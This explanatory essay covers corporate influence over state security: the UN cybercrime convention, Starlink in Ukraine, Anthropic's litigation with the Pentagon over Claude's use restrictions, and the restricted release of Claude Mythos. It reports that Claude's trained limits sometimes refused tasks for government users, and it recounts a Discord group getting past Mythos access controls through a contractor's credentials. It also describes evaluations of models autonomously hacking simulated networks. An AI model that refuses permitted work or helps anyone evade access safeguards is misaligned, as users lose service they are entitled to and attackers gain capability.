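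Russia proposed the UN Convention against Cybercrime in 2017, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. By October 2026 it had 95 signatories, including the European Union but not the United States. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, and it needs forty ratifications to take effect.

The Tech Accord called it a "surveillance treaty" and feared that governments could prosecute security researchers, because the text does not clearly separate people who break into a system to report a flaw from people who do it to steal. The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software have a similar problem. Microsoft also worried that governments could force people with inside knowledge to help bypass security systems.

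Companies have a commercial reason to resist, since answering data requests from dozens of governments costs money and may drive customers away. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, which do not share that interest, also argued that the convention lacked safeguards against repression.

The General Assembly adopted the convention despite the opposition. Governments plan to negotiate a protocol in January 2027 that could add offences. If the convention takes effect, companies in its member states will have to follow the evidence rules.

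### Useful norms or private lawmaking

Defenders of the companies' efforts can point to the deadlock at the UN. Governments have not agreed on any treaty limiting their own hacking since Smith's speech. Companies also see many attacks first and can protect customers in every country with the same update. *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, an early legal comment, described the Digital Switzerland as perhaps the part of Smith's plan most likely to succeed, because companies can adopt standards for themselves faster than states can.

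Private citizens have also started international law before. Smith compared the technology industry to Henry Dunant, the Swiss businessman who helped to found the Red Cross after seeing the wounded at the Battle of Solferino in 1859. Governments signed the first Geneva Convention in 1864. On a much smaller scale, the public core norm also began with a group of experts and later became part of European law.

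Kilovaty accepts that companies can restrain abusive governments, but argues that they are becoming unelected lawmakers. Voters cannot remove them, and freedom of information laws generally do not apply to them. Their norms could still become binding through customary international law, which develops when states repeatedly follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Other governments may see these norms as American rules, written mostly by American companies. Unlike the Red Cross, the companies sell the products the rules cover.

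The WannaCry attack shows how Smith's treaty would have spared them. It would have punished the US government, at least with bad publicity, for keeping the flaw secret. It said nothing about who should pay when a company sells software with such a flaw. Microsoft had issued a free fix for supported versions of Windows two months before the attack, but at first gave the fix for older versions such as Windows XP only to customers who paid for extended support. (Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the fix was free.)

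Kilovaty also doubts that companies can be neutral while they are subject to their home state's laws. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia while it helped Ukraine defend its networks. Taking Ukraine's side was easy to justify, but it was inconsistent with the neutrality Smith had meant by a Digital Switzerland.

Kilovaty is less convincing about how much power the companies have gained. None of their accords binds a government. Kilovaty notes that even the Tallinn Manual, in which legal experts tried to describe how existing law applies to cyber operations, won little support from states. States seem unlikely to accept rules from Microsoft more readily. Russia kept dozens of organisations out of UN meetings without having to explain itself, which suggests that governments do not treat such organisations as lawmakers.

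The complaint about unequal duties is stronger. Companies that want governments to accept binding rules and outside investigators could accept both themselves, but the Tech Accord provides for neither.

### Have the accords changed anyone's conduct?

The best evidence of a change concerns vulnerability disclosure policies, which tell researchers how to report a flaw. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Leading by example* announced that the group's 111 members at the time had agreed to adopt such policies. Outsiders can check whether a company has published one. But some of the largest signatories already had them, so the agreement probably made more difference to the smaller companies.

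Microsoft got its most impressive results through the courts. In 2017 Smith reported that the company had taken down 60 internet domains in 49 countries that a government-linked group was using for attacks. It acted under American court orders, before the Tech Accord existed. WhatsApp later relied on a Californian court in a similar way against NSO.

Governments show even less sign of change. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord publishes a yearly "thermometer" of cyber conflict, which stood at 95 degrees in 2026. The reading was lower than in 2025 only because the group had changed the scale, and the group judged that the situation had worsened. A Ukrainian study cited in the group's report found little evidence that the governments behind the Pall Mall code had changed their behaviour.

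The promise not to help governments attack is the hardest to assess. The *Year 8 Report* describes statements, panel discussions and replies to consultations under this principle and the others, but no case in which a signatory refused a government's request for such help. These requests are usually secret, so a company could have refused or agreed to many of them without anyone outside knowing.

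## Companies that set conditions on military use: Starlink in Ukraine and Anthropic at the Pentagon

Governments' requests to technology companies are usually secret, but two refusals became public. In 2022 SpaceX refused to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. Ukraine had to accept SpaceX's decision because it had no comparable alternative. The Pentagon had other suppliers, so it excluded Anthropic and started replacing Claude.

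### Starlink's record in Ukraine

About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian army used. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals. Musk replied within hours that the service was on. Soldiers soon used it to direct artillery and fly drones. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Jarnecki and Mott, 2025) credits Starlink with "mostly uninterrupted connectivity" for Ukrainian forces.

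The interruptions are harder to establish. Some of the accounts rest on documents or public statements, and others on people whom reporters did not name:

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Musk turns on Starlink at Fedorov's request | Public posts by both men |
| September 2022 | SpaceX asks the Pentagon to take over the cost | Company letter obtained by CNN |
| September 2022 | Musk refuses to extend coverage to Crimea | Musk's own public statement |
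| September 2022 | Musk orders a cut in coverage around Kherson | Unnamed sources cited by Reuters; SpaceX called the report inaccurate |
| February 2023 | SpaceX limits the use of Starlink to control drones | Public statement by its president, Gwynne Shotwell |
| June 2023 | The Pentagon buys Starlink service for Ukraine | Pentagon confirmation, without the terms |
| February 2025 | US negotiators threaten Ukraine with a cut-off | Unnamed sources cited by Reuters; Musk denied it |
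| February 2026 | SpaceX and Ukraine block Russian use | Public statements by Musk and Fedorov |

Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, wrote in 2023 that Musk had told engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast while Ukrainian sea drones were on their way to attack the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson accepted the correction. In the corrected account, Musk declined to extend a service, which is easier to defend than cutting off soldiers who were relying on it.

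Citing three people familiar with the order, Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a cut of this kind in Kherson during Ukraine's 2022 counter-offensive. No document has confirmed the order. According to the report, troops lost contact with their drones, and an attempt to surround Russian forces in the town of Beryslav failed. Ukraine still retook the town in November 2022.

Money also caused friction. In its letter to the Pentagon, SpaceX said that it could not keep funding the service indefinitely and that the next twelve months would cost nearly $400 million. But the company's figures, which CNN also obtained, showed that governments and other donors had fully or partly paid for about 85 per cent of the terminals. Musk dropped the funding request once it became public.

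The Pentagon's 2023 contract made Ukraine less dependent on Musk's goodwill. According to Isaacson, the American military worked out the terms of service. Poland's foreign minister has said his country pays about $50 million a year for Ukraine's terminals. Even so, Musk wrote in March 2025 that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", and then promised never to do so.

Russian troops had by then also obtained Starlink terminals through intermediaries, although SpaceX does not sell to Russia. In January 2026 Ukraine found terminals on Russian attack drones, which allowed operators to steer the drones over long distances. Fedorov, who had just become defence minister, asked SpaceX for help. SpaceX first restricted terminals that were moving at high speed. Ukraine then compiled a list of the terminals its own soldiers, companies and citizens used, and SpaceX blocked the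 rest. Only SpaceX could disconnect terminals, but it needed Ukraine to identify the legitimate ones. This limit was more precise than refusing coverage to a whole area, which affects everyone in it.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon helped Ukraine protect its data and networks. Microsoft detected new data-destroying software in Ukrainian systems just before the invasion, warned the government, and within three hours updated its antivirus product to recognise it. A week earlier, Ukraine's parliament had changed the law to let government data leave the country. Amazon sent portable storage devices to Poland for Ukrainian officials to fill, and by its own count moved more than 10 million gigabytes of data from ministries, universities and businesses. The backups proved useful early on when, according to Microsoft, a Russian missile hit a government data centre.

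Most of these details come from the companies' own accounts, which also served as advertising. But the companies gave these accounts publicly, and Ukraine's government gave both companies awards for their work. No public evidence shows that either company refused a Ukrainian request because of how the army would use the service.

Microsoft and Amazon had less reason than SpaceX to refuse to help Ukraine, because their help involved tasks such as restoring a ministry's files, while Ukraine used Starlink to help target its weapons. Ukraine still took a risk by relying on Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft provided much of its help for free and renewed it for limited periods, so it could have stopped without breaking a long-term contract.

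Jarnecki and Mott, who research technology and security at the Royal United Services Institute in London, compare this work to deputization, in which a government authorises private companies to do some of the state's work. The comparison fits Microsoft and Amazon, which did what Ukraine asked, better than it fits SpaceX, because a deputy does not normally overrule the government that authorised it.

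### Space has a treaty and the cloud does not

The Outer Space Treaty, which Klyman and Piliero suggested as a model for AI, already covers Starlink. Article VI makes the United States responsible for what SpaceX does in space and requires the government to authorise and continually supervise the company, which it does partly through licences from the Federal Communications Commission.

However, Article VI did not help Ukraine, because the treaty does not require a satellite operator to serve any particular customer. Musk did not violate the treaty by refusing coverage in Crimea, and a cut-off in Kherson would not have violated it either.

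The treaty is more useful to states that object to what a company is doing. Russia could complain to Washington about Starlink, because the treaty makes the United States responsible for it. In September 2022 a Russian diplomat also threatened the satellites themselves, warning a UN meeting that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" in space might become a legitimate target for retaliation. The treaty does not settle when such an attack would be lawful.

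No equivalent treaty covers cloud services or AI models. Under the general law of state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's only in limited cases, such as when the state directs or controls that conduct or has given the company governmental powers. A state also must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. If Amazon had deleted Ukraine's files on its own initiative, Ukraine could have sued Amazon but would have had difficulty holding the United States responsible.

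Even if a similar treaty covered AI, American law would still determine whether Anthropic may refuse to sell to the United States.

### What Anthropic refused

The best evidence on the Pentagon dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts both sides accepted. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

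The Pentagon did not object to these prohibitions at first. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In the autumn of 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered officials to include a similar clause in every contract for AI services, so the demand was not aimed only at Anthropic.

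Anthropic gave a different reason for each prohibition. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency could lawfully collect many separate pieces of information about a person, and a model could combine them for millions of people at once. Better models might remove the first objection, but the second would remain until Congress changed the law.

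Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, exchanged drafts for three months. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said the department had other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies give priority to government contracts. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

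### The "supply chain risk" designation

President Trump responded the next afternoon by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments like the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which would have covered even a defence contractor that used Claude only to write marketing brochures. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying the department's sensitive systems. Roger Parloff, who reported on a later hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), called the designation unprecedented.

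Michael argued in a four-page memorandum justifying the designation that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had asked for a role in approving operational decisions, questioned the use of Claude in an active operation, and become increasingly hostile in the press.

The evidence for some of this was thin. Michael explained in court that the "approval role" referred to a meeting at which Anthropic had said the department could call to request an exception to a prohibition. Anthropic meant this as a concession, but an officer in the middle of an operation would reasonably dislike having to phone a supplier. The questioning was a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another contractor. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, the day after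 the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic also could not have done what SpaceX did over Crimea. According to Judge Lin's order, nobody disputed that the company could not see the department's requests to Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Its two prohibitions were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce.

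### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the other statute. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict.

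The two courts then reached opposite conclusions:

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |
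| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether Anthropic gave grounds for concern | No evidence that it would sabotage Claude | It might build in limits that stop military work |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. The first concerns an adversary, a term that is hard to apply to an American company with a Top Secret clearance, while the second concerns a person, which includes a company. The second statute also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design to deny or disrupt its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that this could include the limits a developer trains into its model. He noted that such limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users.

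Anthropic cannot access a copy of Claude that the Pentagon already has, but the Pentagon would want new versions, and Anthropic would train them. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), Katsas found it reasonable to fear that the company might design a new version to refuse work the department considered necessary. This was a fair point, and Michael's memorandum had obscured it.

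On the other hand, the department and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it. The government also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect. Its lawyers there repeatedly cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control, a civilian health agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

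Katsas and Lin disagree more directly about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's timeline, in which Anthropic had advocated limits on AI for years without suffering for it, negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected the clause. Lin replied, in effect, that Anthropic had also kept its restrictions for two years without suffering for it, and that Hegseth first threatened the designation after the argument had reached the newspapers.

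The timing cannot settle this, because Anthropic's final refusal was also a public statement. The memorandum is better evidence. It gave the company's hostility "through the press" as a reason the risk had increased, which supports Lin. But it also cited Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law, which gives Katsas some support too.

Lin was also judging broader measures. Worry about whether Claude will work in a weapons system is a reason to keep it out of weapons systems, but does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for unrelated work, or why the Pentagon would designate a company a danger while negotiating to buy more from it. The appeals court upheld only an exclusion from the department's own supply chain. Its third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute did not authorise even that.

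On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary when the congressional record suggests that the law was meant for different threats. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said on 20 November that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

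In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Neither case had reached a final decision by late November. The Commerce Department's order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June was part of a separate dispute.

Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that Pentagon officials were moving classified work to other models without waiting for the courts. If Anthropic wins the rehearing, it will clear its name but may not get the work back, because Lin's order also leaves the department free to choose its suppliers.

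### Who should decide how a military uses a product

Hegseth argued that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The president and Congress, who control the armed forces, are elected and can be removed if they misuse that power, whereas Amodei is unelected. If every supplier could add prohibitions based on its own ethical views, an officer would need to check all of them before starting an operation.

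Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a more practical version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to the administration. Thayer had filed a brief on the government's side. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that once a company supplies something the military depends on, its continued control over lawful uses creates uncertainty that commanders cannot accept. The Ukrainian experience supports him, because soldiers who plan an attack around a satellite link need to know that it will be available.

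Anthropic accepted more of this than Hegseth suggested. Amodei said in a statement on 26 February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The company replied that a supplier may decide what to sell. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges in May that a government unhappy with Claude could choose not to buy it.

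This is persuasive as long as the government has an alternative, because the refusal does it little harm and elected officials still decide. Hegseth himself said there were many other suppliers. The democratic argument is much stronger when there is only one supplier, or when the supplier withdraws during a war. A fair rule, close to what Anthropic offered, might let companies refuse before they sign but require them to honour a contract until the customer can replace the product.

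"All lawful uses" is also less neutral than it sounds, because the executive branch interprets much of surveillance law itself, often in secret, and the clause would leave Anthropic relying on its customer's reading of the limits. If Congress has failed to keep up with the technology, the best remedy is a new law, since neither the company nor the department is a good substitute for a legislature. Until Congress acts, one of the two will have to set the limits.

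The government could have pressed its demand more openly by using the Defense Production Act. That would have treated Claude as essential, as the Pentagon's behaviour suggested it was, and a court could have decided whether the law allows the government to rewrite a supplier's terms. Hegseth instead called Anthropic a danger, and Lin noted in the order that this contradicted treating Claude as essential.

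Other companies are watching the case because it could affect them too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. A company that expects the same treatment may drop its conditions or decide not to sell to the military. If companies stop selling to the military, the Pentagon would have fewer suppliers and be more dependent on each of them.

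### Do companies now regulate states?

Some people argue that companies now regulate states, rather than just influence them, by enabling a security capability, attaching conditions to it, or withholding it. All three happened in Ukraine. Musk enabled Starlink in February 2022 and withheld it from Crimea that September, and his company later restricted its use with drones. Ukraine had to plan around those decisions, much as a company plans around a regulator's.

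The idea fits the Pentagon dispute poorly. Anthropic set two conditions on military use of Claude, and the Pentagon rejected them and began replacing it. Nothing public suggests that the department gave up any operation because of Anthropic's terms. The government imposed penalties, and Anthropic had to ask a court for relief.

Three differences explain most of this. SpaceX could enforce its decision by changing its coverage, while Anthropic depended on the customer keeping a promise. No other satellite service could have replaced Starlink quickly, whereas the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's competitors. Finally, the Pentagon is part of Anthropic's home government, which can use courts, contracts and emergency powers against the company. Ukraine had no such power over SpaceX and had to rely on persuasion, payment and help from Washington.

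So a company's ability to regulate a state depends heavily on the state, and may be temporary. Ukraine's position improved once other governments were paying for Starlink, and the European Union is building its own satellite network partly to avoid depending on Musk. Anthropic's position would have been stronger if its competitors had insisted on the same two prohibitions. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, but OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that agreement were "safety theater", according to a leaked memorandum.

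A company's home state may also use the company's power for its own ends. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that American negotiators threatened in February 2025 to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink if it did not sign a minerals deal. To Ukraine, such a threat would have looked much the same whether it came from Musk or from the US government.

Jarnecki and Mott propose three ways to make such companies more accountable: membership of international organisations, stronger treaties and national laws, and regular public reports on their international activities. They expect little of this to happen. Membership would not have helped the soldiers at Beryslav, and a treaty would take years. Reports would be the easiest to introduce. If they had to list each military request that a company refused and each service it interrupted, the public would not have waited almost three years for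 an unconfirmed account of what happened near Kherson.

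## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic could not alter or shut down the copies of Claude that the Pentagon already had, but it had full control over a model it had not yet released. On 7 April 2026, while its lawsuits against the Pentagon were under way, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair vulnerabilities in important software. No law required Anthropic to restrict access, and for several months Anthropic, a private company, decided who could use one of the most powerful hacking tools.

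### What the model could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

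The model was also good at writing exploits. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* reports that Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned Firefox vulnerabilities into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training left it to search overnight and found finished exploits in the morning.

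These figures came from Anthropic, which had a product to promote. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own test, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them.

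Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding vulnerabilities, because Project Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in that code and raised four false alarms.

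The difference between finding and exploiting flaws affects the case for restricting the model, because defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also need working exploits. If Epoch AI is right, Mythos Preview improved most at exploitation, the skill attackers need more. Defenders still benefit from that skill, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and lets them spend less time on false alarms.

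### Anthropic as a licensing authority

The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, four of the largest technology companies (Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft), the hardware makers Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, or roughly $2 million for each organisation, and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software.

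The arrangement worked much like a government licensing system, except that Anthropic wrote the rules, chose the licensees and monitored what they did. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explained the criteria a little more fully and announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join, once each had met Anthropic's security requirements. The new members included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. An attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

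This is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with a limited number of licences. It leaves out small hospitals, whose networks may be easy to break into but whose failure would affect few people elsewhere. It also favours large companies. Most smaller competitors of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, had no access to Mythos. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic. Their software is important enough to justify including them, but a public regulator with such close ties to its licensees would have to explain how it had handled those ties.

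Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. The *Financial Times*, citing one unnamed person, listed fourteen of the countries involved. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces the list, which consists of countries friendly to the United States, such as France, India, Japan and South Korea, and includes none in Africa or Latin America.

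Access for governments was uneven. The Korean news site Digital Today lists the US government among the first 50 partners, at a time when the Pentagon was trying to get rid of Claude. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting American civilian networks, had no access two weeks after the launch, according to Tech Brew (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had the model for testing. Other governments' access depended on Anthropic's choice of partners and later also on Washington's decisions, since Anthropic needed American approval that summer before it restored a newer version, Mythos 5, to some US organisations.

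If the Commerce Department refuses an American exporter a licence, the exporter can appeal to a senior official. Anthropic has announced no appeal process for organisations it turns down. In the first months, maintainers of open-source software could apply for access, but most organisations could not. On 6 October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security teams that apply and qualify, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. It has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work of this kind. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), security professionals complained that no federal regulator or truly independent reviewer oversees the leading AI companies.

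Licensees must also accept monitoring. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its page on the current version, says that customers must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse. This is awkward for a bank that wants to scan secret code, so Anthropic is preparing a system that runs automated checks on data stored on the customer's own servers. Chemical companies reached a similar compromise with inspectors, who could check a plant without learning how its processes worked.

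### The Discord group

Members of a group on the chat service Discord told Bloomberg that they had got around the restrictions on Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group used this person's access and guessed the model's online location with the help of information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from the AI training start-up Mercor.

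The group still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

The group had not copied the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its members' access. But hobbyists had used a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Each organisation that later joined Glasswing brought its own staff and contractors, any of whom might give an outsider access.

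### Finding bugs faster than people can fix them

In *Project Glasswing: An initial update* on 22 May, Anthropic said that its partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

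Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The results for the serious bugs show how much human work comes after the scan:

| High- or critical-severity bugs in open-source software, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real vulnerabilities among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
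| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on without checking, because some maintainers wanted them at once. Nine out of ten of the bugs people had checked were real, but almost a third of the real ones were less severe than the model had rated them. Severity is also hard to judge from code alone. The security company VulnCheck points out that a flaw may be in code that no attacker can reach, or that somebody may already have reported it.

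Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, criticized the company in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security. He complained that almost none of the bugs had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. The complaint about details was somewhat unfair at that stage, since security researchers normally keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that the maintainer can fix it. He was right about the patches, which Anthropic said were few partly because of timing and partly because it had not noticed some of them. The company also admitted that Mythos was adding to the work of already overworked maintainers. Many of them are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down.

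Companies that own their code and employ people to maintain it can work much faster. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software. Defenders therefore needed more than access to Mythos, and for volunteer projects that access was probably not the scarcest resource.

### How soon other models caught up

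When it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. The British institute's tests show how the two compared, and what followed:

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
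|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

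GPT-5.5 matched the institute's first result for Mythos Preview almost immediately. But the Glasswing partners had the newer version, which Epoch AI considers much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Epoch AI estimates the gap between the two models at four or five months of normal progress.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that trend. The institute's tests were becoming too easy, so it built harder ones.

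Zero Energy took five months to design and build. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike the earlier networks, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Security specialists from SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that a typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took little more than five hours and cost $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

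The test was still easier than a real attack because OpenAI's safeguards were off and no security team was watching. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results show that by November OpenAI's models could do far more than the Mythos Preview that Anthropic had withheld in April. The institute has yet to test Anthropic's models on Zero Energy, so the results do not show which company is ahead.

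OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to the public by the end of September, less than six months after Project Glasswing began. It did so even though Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a Critical model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The company relied on safeguards to keep the public from using these capabilities.

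### Fable, Mythos and Daybreak

Anthropic had reached a similar policy in a different way. On 2 June it said that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. A week later it made such a model, Claude Fable 5, generally available and released Mythos 5 with restricted access. A US government order took both offline soon afterwards. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether Anthropic's safeguards were closer to ready than its statement suggested or whether it settled for weaker ones than it had wanted.

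The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, use the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas such as hacking and biology, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with fewer restrictions. Anthropic therefore now offers the model to the public but restricts some of what it can do. If someone found a reliable way around the safeguards, Fable would become roughly equivalent to Mythos.

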